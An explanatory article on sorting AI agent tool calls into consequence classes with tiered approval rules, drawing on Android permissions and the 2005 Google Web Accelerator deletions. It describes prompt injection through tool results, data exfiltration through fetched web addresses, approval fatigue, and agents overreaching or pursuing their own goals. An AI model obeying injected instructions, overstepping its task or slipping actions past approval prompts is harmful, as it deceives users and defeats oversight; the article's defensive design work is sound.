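# Classifying AI agent tool calls by consequence for tiered approval

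## Tool calls, consequence classes and approval rules

An AI agent is a language model that can act through software as well as produce text. It acts by making tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as searching a mailbox for the word "invoice" or deleting a folder. Some calls only look up information, while others send messages to strangers, spend money or permanently delete files. Nobody can review every call closely, so many designers sort calls into consequence classes based on their effects on the world. They give each class an approval rule, which sets what must happen before a call runs. The rule can allow the call without conditions, require a log entry or a user's consent, or forbid the call. A tier is a level of approval strictness and may include several classes.

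Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trace the idea of classifying tool calls by consequence to the type-and-effect systems of the late 1980s, which let a compiler work out what a piece of code may read or change. An agent's tools raise the same question under worse conditions, because other people often wrote them and the model chooses which to call while the user isn't watching.

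### How a call travels and who can stop it

The model executes nothing itself. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used open standard for exchanging tool descriptions and calls between programs. In MCP, the host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls, and a server is a program that offers tools to a host. Servers are often written by someone other than the host's developer. MCP's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing consent and does not let servers see the whole conversation or one another.

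First the host requests a list of tools from each server. The server returns each tool's name, description and schema of permitted arguments, sometimes with annotations, which are the tool author's labels for how the tool behaves. The host passes this list to the model. When the model produces a call, the host determines whether to send it to the server. If the host sends it, the server runs the tool and returns a result, which the host adds to the model's next input.

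That last step exposes the agent to prompt injection, in which content the agent reads contains hidden instructions that the model may follow as if the user had given them. A mailbox search might return a message that says "forward the latest contracts to this address", and the call that follows looks like any other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three other causes of dangerous calls (overeagerness, honest mistakes about what an action will affect, and a model with goals of its own) and says the defence in all four cases is to block the action. Much of the appeal of sorting by consequence is that the check does not depend on knowing why the model made the call.

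The obvious place to request a person's approval is the host, before it forwards a tool call to the server. The server can also request approval after it receives the call, using a Model Context Protocol (MCP) feature called elicitation. It sends the user a question through the host, and the user can accept, decline or cancel. A server written by a careless or hostile author will not request approval, so only the host's request is independent of whoever wrote the tool. Users can also decide approvals before any work starts by setting standing rules.

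The Model Context Protocol specification requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol cannot enforce this. Its page on tools lets each application decide how to ask for consent. The page recommends prompting users before "sensitive operations", showing them the inputs, and keeping a log for later audit. Consequence classes try to identify which operations are sensitive.

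### Five classes and their usual rules

| Class | What a call does | Example tools | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Returns information and changes nothing | Search mail; list files | Run |
| Write | Changes the user's own data in a way the user can correct | Edit a customer record; create a calendar entry | Run and log |
| Communicate | Reaches other people | Send an email; post publicly | Ask |
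| Transact | Moves money or makes a commitment | Pay an invoice; place an order | Ask with details shown |
| Destroy | Removes or overwrites data beyond easy recovery | Delete a folder; drop a database table | Refuse, or ask with details shown if the task needs it |

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates the first two rows. In the automatic mode Anthropic describes, tools on a fixed list, none of which can modify anything, run without a check. Edits inside the project folder also run without a check, because version control keeps the earlier text and a programmer can review the change. All other calls, including shell commands and web requests, form a third tier, and a separate model checks each one.

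Within a consequence class, repeating a call can matter as much as making it the first time. A call is idempotent if making it several times leaves the same state as making it once, as with moving a meeting to Tuesday. Sending an email is not idempotent, so an agent that retries because the tool's reply was lost sends the email twice. Some transactions also allow compensation, a second action that offsets an effect that can't be undone exactly, as a refund does for a payment.

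"Ask with details shown" is a separate rule because approval prompts vary widely in what they show the user. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products show only "Allow this action?", while others show the raw command, which programmers can judge but most other people cannot. Even a programmer may learn little from the command. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Useful details describe the effect, such as the payee and amount of a payment, or what a deletion will remove and whether a copy exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, also recommends that vendors show in the prompt whether an action is recoverable.

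The rule for when to refuse a call is the least settled. Kovalenko and Redchych allow a deletion once the user confirms it. Anthropic has a category that its automatic check should never approve, but *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that this category is meant for sending code or secrets outside.

### Published schemes side by side

Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office assistant with 18 tools and assigned each tool one of four effects. A pure tool computes from its arguments alone (for example, turning "next Friday" into a date), a read tool looks at stored data, a write tool makes a change that someone can correct later, and a destructive tool does something nobody can undo. Each effect has a rule for how the model should behave.

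Other schemes classify tools but don't set approval rules. NIST, the US standards institute, based *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (2025) on a workshop of about 140 experts. It classifies tools by what they may change and by whether the agent works with trusted or untrusted material. The mildest combination is reading a company's own documents, and the most severe is controlling a whole computer on the open internet. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, uses a different NIST division, into perception, reasoning and action, to count 177,436 public tools and track the growing share that act.

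Two further schemes relate more directly to approval. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a proposal for business software, classifies tools as read, write or commit, where a commit is any call whose effects are irreversible or reach beyond the caller's own scope. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave people without a software background four plain categories and let them choose a rule for each.

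| Scheme | Classes | Rule attached | Where sending an email falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kovalenko and Redchych | Pure; read; write; destructive | Pure: skip if the value is already known. Read: do not repeat unless a write came between. Write: read the current state first. Destructive: propose, then wait for confirmation | Destructive |
| NIST | Read only, constrained write or write, each in a trusted or untrusted environment | None | Constrained write, if the tool does only that |
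| Stein | Perception; reasoning; action | None | Action, together with editing a file |
| *Agent-First Tool API* | Read; write; commit | Commit: always preview, and possibly approval | Commit, since it leaves the caller's scope |
| Yan | Spend money; send or publish; delete; access private information | Allow, ask or never, at the user's choice | Send or publish |

The schemes differ in the last column. Under classification by mechanism, an email is an addition, because a mailbox gains a message and nothing is deleted. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) reports 8,079 writes that agents made to apps outside the set they were meant to use, sorted by type of web request. Of these, 97.1% fell under "sends or creates something", most often an email or text to the person who had set the task, and 1.8% were deletions. A host that asked for approval only before deletions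 would have allowed nearly all of these writes without asking.

Kovalenko and Redchych classify calls by consequence instead. They count sending a message as destructive because the recipients have read it, whatever happened to the mailbox. Their "destructive" class covers sending and paying as well as deleting, so it is wider than in many other schemes. Before any training on their data, the small model they tested behaved more in line with the narrower sense. It asked for confirmation before two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending, and it made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks.

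*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026), a severity scale for attacks on agents, takes a middle position. It treats every email as irreversible but sets the level by recipient, so an email can rank with deleting a file, or one level higher if it goes to an outside recipient. For approval, classifying emails by consequence seems better, since a user cannot take back a message once someone has read it. The drawback is that every email requires a prompt.

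Some sectors will want more detailed classifications than these. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) has twelve classes, graded by how hard the action is to undo. Drafting an email for a person to send counts as fully reversible. Blocking a card or trading within a cancellation window is partly reversible, and filing a suspicious-activity report is irreversible with legal effect.

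### An office assistant making 200 calls a day

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of classes affects a working day. An office assistant has six tools and makes 200 calls. In the stricter design, the host requests approval before every call, which follows the wording of the MCP specification. In the tiered design, reads and writes run without approval, and the host requests approval for everything else, including deletions. It also requests approval for every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), because shell commands can do almost anything.

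| Tool | Class | Calls a day | Prompts, every call approved | Prompts, tiered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Read | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Edit record | Write | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Send mail | Communicate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Pay invoice | Transact | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Delete folder | Destroy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Run shell command | Any | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Total | | 200 | 200 | 40 |

Tiering cuts approval prompts from 200 a day to 40. A cruder rule that exempts reading and requires approval for every other action cuts them to 80. If the host also classifies email as a harmless addition under the tiered system, the number falls from 40 to 20. Participants in Yan's study who approved every action spent about 142 seconds on 18 actions, or roughly eight seconds each. At that pace, 200 prompts take 26 minutes and 40 take a little over five.

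Frequent requests for consent take time, but a bigger problem is approval fatigue, the habit of approving without reading. Anthropic has published the largest test of it in these sources. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, but most of those commands are presumably safe, so the company paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic reports that 13.6% of them caught it, and that the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. On the invented day above, a user who has to approve every call passes the fiftieth prompt a quarter of the way through, while a user with tiers never reaches it. The exact rates may not carry over to an office, because the testers were not working on their own code and Anthropic was making the case for an automatic reviewer that it sells.

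Repeated approval is also poor evidence of what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that it may reflect habit or a need to keep the work moving rather than growing trust. An "always allow" button turns such an approval into a permanent permission, and each click lets more actions run without review.

Showing users fewer prompts does not guarantee that they will answer the remaining ones better. Yan had 113 people supervise the same scripted day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who set standing rules by category saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but their rate of blocking the seven overreaching actions was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who approved each action individually. When a prompt for one of the seven appeared, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Yan treats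 this comparison of approval rates as exploratory because each person's own rules determined which prompts appeared. Still, it counts against the idea that users who see fewer prompts will read each one more carefully.

### Where the classes give way

The table above put each tool but one in a single row, which flatters the method.

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) reports sorting the 69 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, by hand into 44 local reads and 24 writes or outward actions. The remaining tool fetches a web page and fits neither group, because the page's address can carry data out. For example, requesting an address that contains an account number sends that number to whoever runs the site. Other reads are unwelcome even though they change nothing. Yan therefore records data sensitivity separately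 from the type of action, so that opening a bank record counts as both a read and a disclosure of financial data. The participants seem to have agreed, since ten of the 16 "never" rules they set concerned private information, more than spending, sending and deleting combined.

The consequence of a write depends on its target. The assistant's "edit record" tool can correct a customer's phone number or replace the account into which the company pays a supplier, and the second edit may do more harm than deleting any folder. Anthropic gives the example of a programmer's push, which uploads code to a shared repository. The push is routine if the repository is the team's own, but a leak if it is public. Sometimes even the call's arguments are not enough to classify it. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* requires checking the calendar entry to grade the rescheduling of a meeting, since the call may name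 the event without naming the people who will receive the change.

The shell command is a composite tool, meaning that its calls can fall into several classes depending on their arguments. Yan's software allows several labels per tool and applies the strictest matching rule. This is safe, but it makes a harmless file listing wait for approval just as a deletion would. A host can instead examine each command or run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks or accounts a call can affect.

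Someone also has to assign the class. The tool's author knows the tool best, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets authors mark a tool as read-only, destructive, idempotent or open to the outside world. These annotations are unenforced hints, and the MCP page on tools tells client software to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The organisation that deploys the agent can sort the tools by hand, which is manageable for 69 tools but tedious for thousands that change. A language model can also sort them from their names and descriptions. Yan tried this on a deliberately difficult set of tools and then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The model's labels let through 14% of the tools that the rule should have stopped, and stopped 4% that it should have let through. Yan concludes that the labels are not reliable enough to serve alone as a security boundary.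 Three human annotators agreed closely with one another on the same material, but they too read only the descriptions, which can be false.

Choosing the rule is a separate decision from choosing the class, and different people can make the two decisions. Yan let users choose the rules, and they picked "ask" for 114 of 140, which deferred most decisions until a call arrived.

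## How Android sorts app permissions into levels

Android, Google's operating system for phones, centrally sets both the risk class of each app permission and the rule for approving it. It keeps a list of the things an app may want to do beyond its own files and gives each one a protection level. Android Developers, Google's documentation site, defines a protection level as the risk that a permission implies, together with the procedure the system follows when deciding whether to grant it.

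An app's developer declares which permissions the app needs, but cannot choose their levels. Google sets the levels for the permissions that protect the phone itself. Developers can also define their own permissions, but only to control how other apps use their app.

### What each level covers

The table follows Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, with some examples from older documentation and research.

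| Level | What it covers | Example | How an app gets it | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Data and actions outside the app's sandbox that pose very little risk | Change the wallpaper | Automatically, at installation | An entry in the app store's list |
| Dangerous | Private data, and actions that affect the phone or other apps more substantially | Read the calendar | The user allows it when the app asks | A dialog with "allow" and "deny" |
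| Signature | Functions reserved for apps signed with the same certificate as the app or system that defined the permission | Delete installed apps | Automatically, if the certificates match | No dialog |
| Special | Particularly powerful operations | Draw over other apps | The user turns it on in the system settings | A page of switches |

A certificate identifies who signed an app, so in practice the signature level reserves the phone's most sensitive functions for the manufacturer's software. If another app requests one of them, Android ignores the request without asking the user. The nearest equivalent among the approval rules for agents is a refusal that users cannot override, even if they are tired or deceived.

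Android's levels do not depend on whether an app is reading or writing. Changing the wallpaper is a write, but Android allows it automatically because the worst it can do is annoy the user. Reading the calendar changes nothing, but Android shows a permission dialog first because the calendar is private. The usual scheme for agents, which lets reads run freely and puts stricter rules on writes, would reverse these two decisions. Android's approach is closer to that of the participants in Yan's study, who set most of their "never" rules on private information.

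Android also groups related permissions so that users see fewer dialogs. For example, the permissions to send and receive text messages might share a group, according to Android Developers. This saves a prompt, but the same request then covers receiving messages, which only takes in information, and sending them, which reaches other people and may cost money.

### Asking once, at installation

Before Android 6.0, a user who pressed "Download" in the app store saw a page listing the app's permissions and could either accept them all or cancel. Android's designers asked for approval once, before installation, because they expected frequent prompts to teach people to press "OK" on any dialog.

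Adrienne Porter Felt, then at the University of California, Berkeley, led much of the early research into whether this worked. *Android Permissions* (2012), by Felt, Ha and colleagues, surveyed 308 Android users online and observed 25 others in person. The people observed, who thought the study was about how they chose apps, searched for a coupon app and installed it on their own phones while a researcher noted whether they looked at the permissions. Of the 24 whose attention the researchers could assess, four (17%) looked, ten knew about the list but skipped it, and ten had never noticed it. In the survey, 17.5% of respondents said they had looked at permissions the last time they installed an app.

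Few people understood the warnings even when they read them. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what a permission allowed, and only eight of 302 got all three right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones, though about half of the answers were at least partly correct. In the interviews, participants explained the permissions of an app they had recently used, and on average described 39% of them correctly. When asked whether that app could send text messages without their knowledge, nine of the 25 participants answered correctly, which was no better than guessing.

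Some of the confusion came from how Android sorted the permissions. The warning page showed broad category headings in large type above the specific permissions, and people read the headings. Permission to place phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and nearly as many respondents thought it let an app charge their credit card as thought it let an app place calls. Participants also had trouble working out what an app could not do. To know that an app can't send texts, a user has to know that texting needs a separate permission and then notice that the list doesn't include it. One participant with some experience writing Android apps got this wrong.

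The warnings did help a minority. Five of the 25 interviewees knew about permissions and understood them fairly well, and Felt and colleagues suggest that such users could protect others by writing critical reviews. More than half of the survey respondents claimed to have rejected an app over its permissions, but only a fifth of the interviewees could describe a specific time they had done so. Android's designers had feared that users would get into the habit of ignoring warnings, and asking at installation did not prevent this. About 90% of apps displayed a warning, and three of the ten people who skipped the permission list said they used to read it.

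### A procedure for deciding when to ask

If people have limited attention for prompts, the designer has to decide which permissions deserve it. *How to Ask For Permission* (Felt, Egelman and colleagues, 2012) proposed choosing a method of granting each permission separately, when most platforms used one method for all of them. The proposal starts from two principles, that a platform should ask for the user's attention only when the consequences are severe and that it should avoid interrupting whatever the user is doing. Felt and colleagues' slides for the proposal cite a 2010 study of Windows in which 95% of participants consented to fake security prompts.

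Their procedure asks up to five questions about a permission:

1. Can the user undo the action with minimal effort? If so, grant the permission automatically.
2. If an app abused it, would the result be merely annoying? If so, grant it automatically.
3. Does the user normally start the action? If so, use a trusted interface.
4. Can the user alter the action before it happens? If so, use a trusted interface.
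5. Must the action work at a time when the user can't approve it? If not, show a dialog when the app needs the permission. If so, ask at installation.

A trusted interface is a button, picker or review screen that the operating system draws inside an app. When a user picks two photos from the system's own chooser, that choice gives the app access to only those two. Granting access this way doesn't interrupt the user, because choosing the photos is already part of the task. Felt and colleagues give the example of text messages on the iPhone. An app could write a message and fill in the recipient, but the system then showed an editable preview and sent the message only when the user pressed "send".

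They applied the procedure to 83 permissions drawn from several phone platforms, using a survey of 3,115 smartphone users to identify the mild ones.

| Method | Example | Share of the 83 permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic grant | Make the phone vibrate | 55% |
| Trusted interface | Choose photos to share | 23% |
| Dialog at the time of use | Read the phone's location | 16% |
| Warning at installation | Delete the messages on a stolen phone | 6% |

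Automatic grants come with the condition that the phone should show which app last changed a setting and, where possible, offer to reverse the change. The user can then find and remove an app that abuses the permission. Felt and colleagues expect this to deter abuse because developers don't want bad reviews. They acknowledge that automatic grants could work poorly if many apps had a motive to abuse the same permission.

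The evidence for the procedure is thin. Felt and colleagues checked it against the 20 most popular free iPhone apps and found that users would see an average of 0.25 dialogs per app, all of which Apple already showed. They did not test whether fewer dialogs would lead people to make better decisions. Yan's later experiment with agents gives some reason to doubt that they would, since people who saw fewer prompts approved more of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

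### Asking at the time of use

Android 6.0, released in 2015, adopted part of this approach. According to the Android Open Source Project documentation, Android requires apps to request dangerous permissions while they are running and treats normal permissions as before. Users could also refuse one permission and keep the app. Previously, according to the software company TMS Outsource, they had to accept every permission or not install the app. In their 2012 user study, Felt and colleagues had advised against letting people choose permissions individually until they understood them better.

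Asking later gives the user some context that the old list could not. Android Developers recommends that a voice message app request the microphone only after the user presses the record button, so the user knows what the request is for.

Later versions limited how long an approval lasts. Android 11, released in 2020, added an "Only this time" option for location, the microphone and the camera. It also began withdrawing sensitive permissions from apps the user had not opened for several months. Google's current overview still lists the four levels in the table above.

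Apple introduced permission requests at the time of use before Android did, and its requests covered fewer permissions. In 2012 its phones displayed dialogs for only two permissions, location and notifications, while Android listed 124 at installation. By 2015 Apple's dialogs also covered contacts and photos, and app developers could add a sentence explaining the request. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) cites a study in which users were more likely to agree when a request included such an explanation. This effect could be useful for an agent's requests, but it is also a risk, because a persuasive reason from the party that wants approval is not evidence that the action is safe.

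### What happens after the user agrees

Once an app has a phone permission, it can keep using that permission without asking. Wijesekera and colleagues measured how often this happens by modifying Android 4.1.1 to record every attempt by an app to use a protected resource. For a week, 36 people used phones running the modified system as their main phones. The phones logged 27 million requests, or more than 100,000 per person per day. Three quarters of the requests came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60% came while the screen was off.

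Most of these requests were trivial, such as checking whether the phone had a network connection. The researchers therefore looked more closely at 12 permissions for which the 2012 procedure recommends a dialog, including those for location and text messages. Apps requested these an average of 213 times an hour, which was too often to ask the user every time.

At the end of the week, each participant saw screenshots from moments when an app had used one of the 12 permissions, and said whether they would have blocked it. Of the 36 participants, 30 would have blocked at least one request. Across all 423 screenshots, participants would have blocked 35% of the requests. In about half of those cases they thought the app didn't need the access for what it was doing, and in about a third they considered the data too private. These refusals had no consequences for the participants, whereas a real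 refusal can break an app. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, denying apps data or feeding them false data broke a third of those tested. The 35% is therefore a better measure of discomfort than of how often people would press "deny".

The circumstances of a request affected the answers. Participants would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see or otherwise tell were running, and 43% of requests from apps hidden in the background. The researchers also built statistical models to predict each answer. For requests made while the screen was on, the best model used the person, the app and whether the app was visible, and adding the type of permission did not improve it. This suggests that when permissions are all sensitive, people's decisions depend more on the situation than on the type of data. It does not mean that the type of data is irrelevant, because the models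 with and without permission type differed only slightly and all 12 permissions were sensitive to begin with.

A system that asks once and remembers the answer may not match what the user would decide later. Wijesekera and colleagues looked at cases in which a participant had judged the same app using the same permission twice. The first answer matched the later one only 51.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 83.5% when the app was either visible both times or hidden both times. A system that asked separately for visible and hidden use would have shown each person an average of 34 dialogs in the first week, and the researchers expected far fewer after that.

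The "always allow" button in an agent product is the same kind of standing grant. If it covers a whole tool, the user's answer in one situation also applies in others where they might have answered differently. Agents have no exact counterpart to app visibility on a phone, but the closest factors seem to be whether the user is following the work and whether the call serves the task the user set.

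### What apps request and what they need

The studies above concern users. The permission system also depends on developers requesting the right permissions, which they can do only if they know which permissions each action needs.

In *Android Permissions Demystified*, Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011) checked Android's permission documentation against the system's behaviour. They modified Android 2.2 to log every permission check, called the system's functions with automatically generated inputs, and fixed failed tests by hand. To confirm that a call required a permission, they checked that it failed without the permission and succeeded with it. Their tests covered 85% of the functions available to apps and found 1,259 that required a permission. The documentation gave requirements for 78, and six of those entries did not match the system's behaviour, including one that named a dangerous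 permission where a normal one was enough.

The researchers then built a tool that compared the permissions an app requested with those its code could use, and ran it on 940 apps. About a third requested more permissions than they needed. The researchers also inspected a sample of 40 apps by hand. The tool had flagged 18 of these, and 17 of the 18 did have unnecessary permissions.

Most of the extra permissions looked like honest mistakes. Among the over-privileged apps whose code the tool could fully trace, 56% had only one extra permission. Some developers picked permissions whose names sounded relevant, and others copied bad advice from message boards. Many requested the camera permission although their app only opened the phone's own camera app, which already had it. Still, each mistake added a line to a warning that few people read and gave an attacker who took over the app another permission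 to use.

Android could tolerate poor documentation because it did not rely on documentation to enforce permissions. The checks run in a system process outside the app, so an app without permission to send texts fails when it tries, whatever its developer wrote or believed. Felt and colleagues point out that this protection depends on Google's programmers having put a check everywhere one was needed, since Android 2.2 had no central policy. The host in an agent system can run similar checks because every call passes through it, but it often has to rely on the tool author's description of what a call will do once the server receives it.

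### How far the phone precedent reaches

A single company defined all 134 permissions in Android 2.2. They covered hardware and data that the company had itself put on the phone, so it could examine each permission and assign a level before any app used it. An agent's host, by contrast, may connect to a server written after the host's developer defined the classes. Android's levels are workable because the list of permissions is finite, and agents have such a list only where an organisation restricts them to tools it has already reviewed.

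App permissions and agent tool calls also differ in where their arguments come from. Android's permission to send texts covers any message to any number. That breadth is tolerable partly because a developer wrote the code that picks the number. The code stays the same until the next update, and bad behaviour may show up in reviews. An agent's model generates new arguments for each call, and a hostile web page it has just processed may influence them. A hundred harmless emails from an agent are therefore weaker evidence that the next one will be harmless than they would be from an ordinary app.

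Android also had this problem in some cases. Felt and colleagues found functions whose permission requirements changed with their arguments, and had to handle these manually. Their tool also raised three false alarms in the sample of 40 apps. Two came from apps that ran shell commands, which reached protected functions by a route the researchers had not mapped.

The 2012 decision procedure transfers better than the list of levels because it classifies an action by its properties, so nobody has to list the action in advance. For the office assistant with six tools, editing a customer record passes the first test if the host keeps the old version. Sending an email fails the first two tests, and the user did not start it in the sense Felt and colleagues meant, since the model composed it. But the user can alter the email, so the procedure calls for an editable draft with a "send" button, drawn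 by the host. Searching the mailbox, which the tiered design allowed 120 times a day without a prompt, also fails the first two tests, because nobody can undo a disclosure and abuse of the search would be worse than annoying. Letting the user choose in advance which folders the agent may search would fit the procedure better than either 120 dialogs or none.

An agent that works overnight reaches the procedure's fifth question because it needs approval for actions that will happen while the user is asleep. The only option left is to ask for permission in advance, which Felt and colleagues recommend only as a last resort. This applied to 6% of permissions on phones, but it could apply to most of the consequential calls made by agents meant to work unattended.

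Android's levels apply to one permission at a time, so they don't account for permissions that are riskier in combination. For example, an app with access to both contacts and the internet can upload the whole address book. When Felt and colleagues ran their online survey in September 2011, the installation page still warned users about "Full Internet access", and 41% of the 109 people who answered a question about it knew that it let an app send information to the app's server. Y-Security's *Android Platform APIs*, a guide to testing the security of apps, now gives internet access as its example of a normal permission, which Android grants without asking. That level is reasonable for internet access alone, since an app needs the permission for any connection and users would soon ignore a dialog for each one. Researchers have built tools that check for risky sets of permissions at installation.

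Android asks the user before an app reads their contacts, which gives them one chance to stop the app from uploading them. If an agent can read anything without approval, and its host counts fetching a web page as reading, the agent can send the user's mailbox to a stranger without showing a prompt.

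## Web requests meant only to read, and the 2005 Google Web Accelerator

Programs fetched web pages without anyone's approval long before AI agents existed. Browsers and other software request pages from websites using a protocol called HTTP. Every HTTP request specifies a method, which indicates the kind of operation the sender wants, and HTTP's designers labelled some methods "safe" for programs to use without approval. In May 2005 Google released a program that relied on this label to speed up browsing, and within two days people were reporting lost data.

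### What "safe" means

Clicking an ordinary link sends a GET request, which retrieves a page. Submitting a form often sends a POST request, which may run a program or send an email, as thoughtbot's *http safety doesnt happen by accident* explains.

Fielding's *HTTP Semantics* (2022), published as RFC 9110, is the current standard and defines a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only. The client (the program making the request) neither requests nor expects any change at the website, though the website may still do more than the client asks. Most websites add a line to a log for every request, and the log could eventually fill the disk and crash the site. Following an advertising link often charges the advertiser. Both requests still count as safe because the client did not ask for these effects and is not accountable for them.

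Safety is also different from idempotence. HTTP's DELETE method is idempotent because repeating a deletion changes nothing further, but the first one may destroy the only copy.

| Method | Usual purpose | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | Retrieve a page | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replace a record with a new version | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Remove a record | No | Yes |
| POST | Submit a form or post a message | No | No |

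A program can repeat an idempotent request if the connection fails before the reply arrives. Only safe methods are meant for requests that no person decided to make, such as those from search engine crawlers. If an agent's host treated "idempotent" as "harmless", it would let deletions run without approval, because they are idempotent too.

### How the accelerator deleted data

Google launched Web Accelerator as a test on Wednesday 4 May 2005. The program ran on the user's computer and fetched linked pages in advance so that they would appear quickly if the user clicked. That same week 37signals, a Chicago software company, launched Backpack, a web application for organising personal information. Some Backpack users soon reported that their pages were disappearing.

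37signals described the cause on its blog, in Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). A deletion happened in four steps:

1. A user logged in and opened a page that contained a "delete this" link.
2. The accelerator sent a GET request to the address behind the link, as it did for other links on the page.
3. The request came from the computer of someone who had logged in, so Backpack accepted it as the user's own.
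4. Backpack deleted the item.

The developers had added an "Are you sure?" box to such links, but the box came from a script that the browser ran only when someone clicked. The accelerator requested the address without clicking, so the box never appeared.

*Googles Accelerator Breaks Web Apps, Security* (Hicks, 2005) reports that within 30 minutes of finding the cause, 37signals began refusing any request with a header that marked it as an advance fetch. Hicks also spoke to a web programmer who could not stay logged in to his email, apparently because the accelerator kept following the "sign out" link.

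Nobody seems to have counted the losses. Hicks reports complaints from "a few users" of 37signals, and a commenter on the company's post described losing sales leads from a company database. Another commenter tried the accelerator on administrative pages with delete links and lost nothing. Google had tried to exclude dangerous links. Marissa Mayer, its director of consumer web products, told Hicks that the program skipped links containing a question mark, since these typically performed functions such as deletion. Because this rule depended on a link's text rather than its effect, the program would skip `page?do=delete`, the example of a badly designed link in RFC 9110, but follow `page/delete`, even if both links deleted the page.

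### Who was at fault

Under the standard in force in 2005, GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve data. In the comments on 37signals' post, the programmer Ryan Tomayko argued that Google had followed the standard and the applications had not. He compared unsafe links to pages that worked in only one company's browser, because both restrict which programs can use a site.

David Heinemeier Hansson defended the applications by arguing that "SHOULD NOT" is weaker than "must not". Many developers had thought a login page justified an exception, since it had always kept crawlers out. "Having a standard is not an excuse for not looking out the windows," he wrote. Tomayko agreed that Google should scale the program back, but he expected more software like it and thought applications would have to cope.

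In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, Willison (2005) first sided with Hansson but changed his mind the same day, after learning that a malicious web page could make a logged-in visitor's browser request a delete link. The links were therefore dangerous even without the accelerator. He later added that switching to POST would not stop such attacks.

Developers also had a practical reason for using links. Bicking pointed out in *Breaking the Web We Have* that HTML offered no way to make an ordinary link send a POST request, so a developer who wanted a small "delete" beside each item to send one had to use a form or a script. Jason Fried, the president of 37signals, conceded to Hicks that deletions should technically use buttons, but thought Google should have allowed for the many sites that departed from the standard. Mayer said Google would redesign the program if its assumption about question marks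 proved wrong. When Google brought the accelerator back that October, Bicking complained in *Google at it again* (2005) that it had apparently stopped sending the header that sites used to block it.

If an address contains an instruction to perform an unsafe action, RFC 9110 now requires the website's owner to disable that action for requests that use a safe method. This makes the owner accountable, but it does not restore a page that such a request has already deleted. Google's mistake was to treat a convention that most sites followed as if every site enforced it. A host that runs every "read" tool without approval similarly assumes that every developer has made sure those tools only read.

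The "Are you sure?" box failed to stop the Web Accelerator, and a confirmation that exists only on a web page will also fail to stop an agent that sends requests directly. The check therefore belongs in the host or in the system that carries out the deletion.

### Reads that change something

Even a well-behaved website or tool may change something when it returns information. The office assistant from the first section could run into several such cases.

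| Call | What it changes | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Open an unread message | The mail program marks it as read, and the user may overlook it | Retrieve messages without marking them |
| Follow a one-time link | The link stops working for the user | Ask first |
| Run a search that a supplier charges for | The bill grows | Set a spending limit |
| Open a record for editing | The database locks it, so colleagues cannot change it | Open it for viewing only, or release the lock after a time |
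| Run a database query that calls a stored function | The function may write to the database | Use an account that cannot write |

Bicking wrote in 2005 that opening an email should be a GET request and should also mark the message as read, and that he had seen no reasonable way for HTTP to accommodate both. A commenter on 37signals' post described systems that locked a record for whoever had opened it. An accelerator that followed every link on a page could have locked all the linked records.

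Automation multiplies the small side effects of reading. Another commenter asked whether site owners could handle 20 times their usual traffic overnight, even if every request only read data. Gruber (2005) objected that fetching pages nobody would look at distorted sites' visitor statistics. An agent that summarises a mailbox can likewise mark hundreds of messages as read in a minute, whereas a person opening them one at a time would notice the change.

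Almost every system keeps a log, so requiring approval for every read with a side effect would bring back the excessive prompts that tiers are supposed to prevent. RFC 9110 has a more useful test, which is that reasonable use of a safe method should not cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the website. Writing a log entry passes, but using up a password-reset link fails because the user loses something. A query that puts an unusual load on the website also fails. Marking one message as read probably passes, but marking a whole mailbox does not if the user relies on those marks to see what still needs an answer.

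### Fetching an address sends its contents

As noted in the first section, a web address can carry data out even if the page doesn't exist. Such a fetch changes nothing the user owns, but it belongs in the communicate class because it delivers information to the site's owner.

Other people may also see the address. *Information exposure through query strings in url*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, lists web logs and browser history among the places where query string values end up, even if the connection is encrypted. *The Silent Spill* (2026) examined 6,094,475 addresses from public scanning services, paste sites and web archives, and identified 12,331 potential exposures of sensitive data, about one for every 500 addresses. These were accidental leaks in addresses that were already public, so the figure does not measure how often agents leak data this way.

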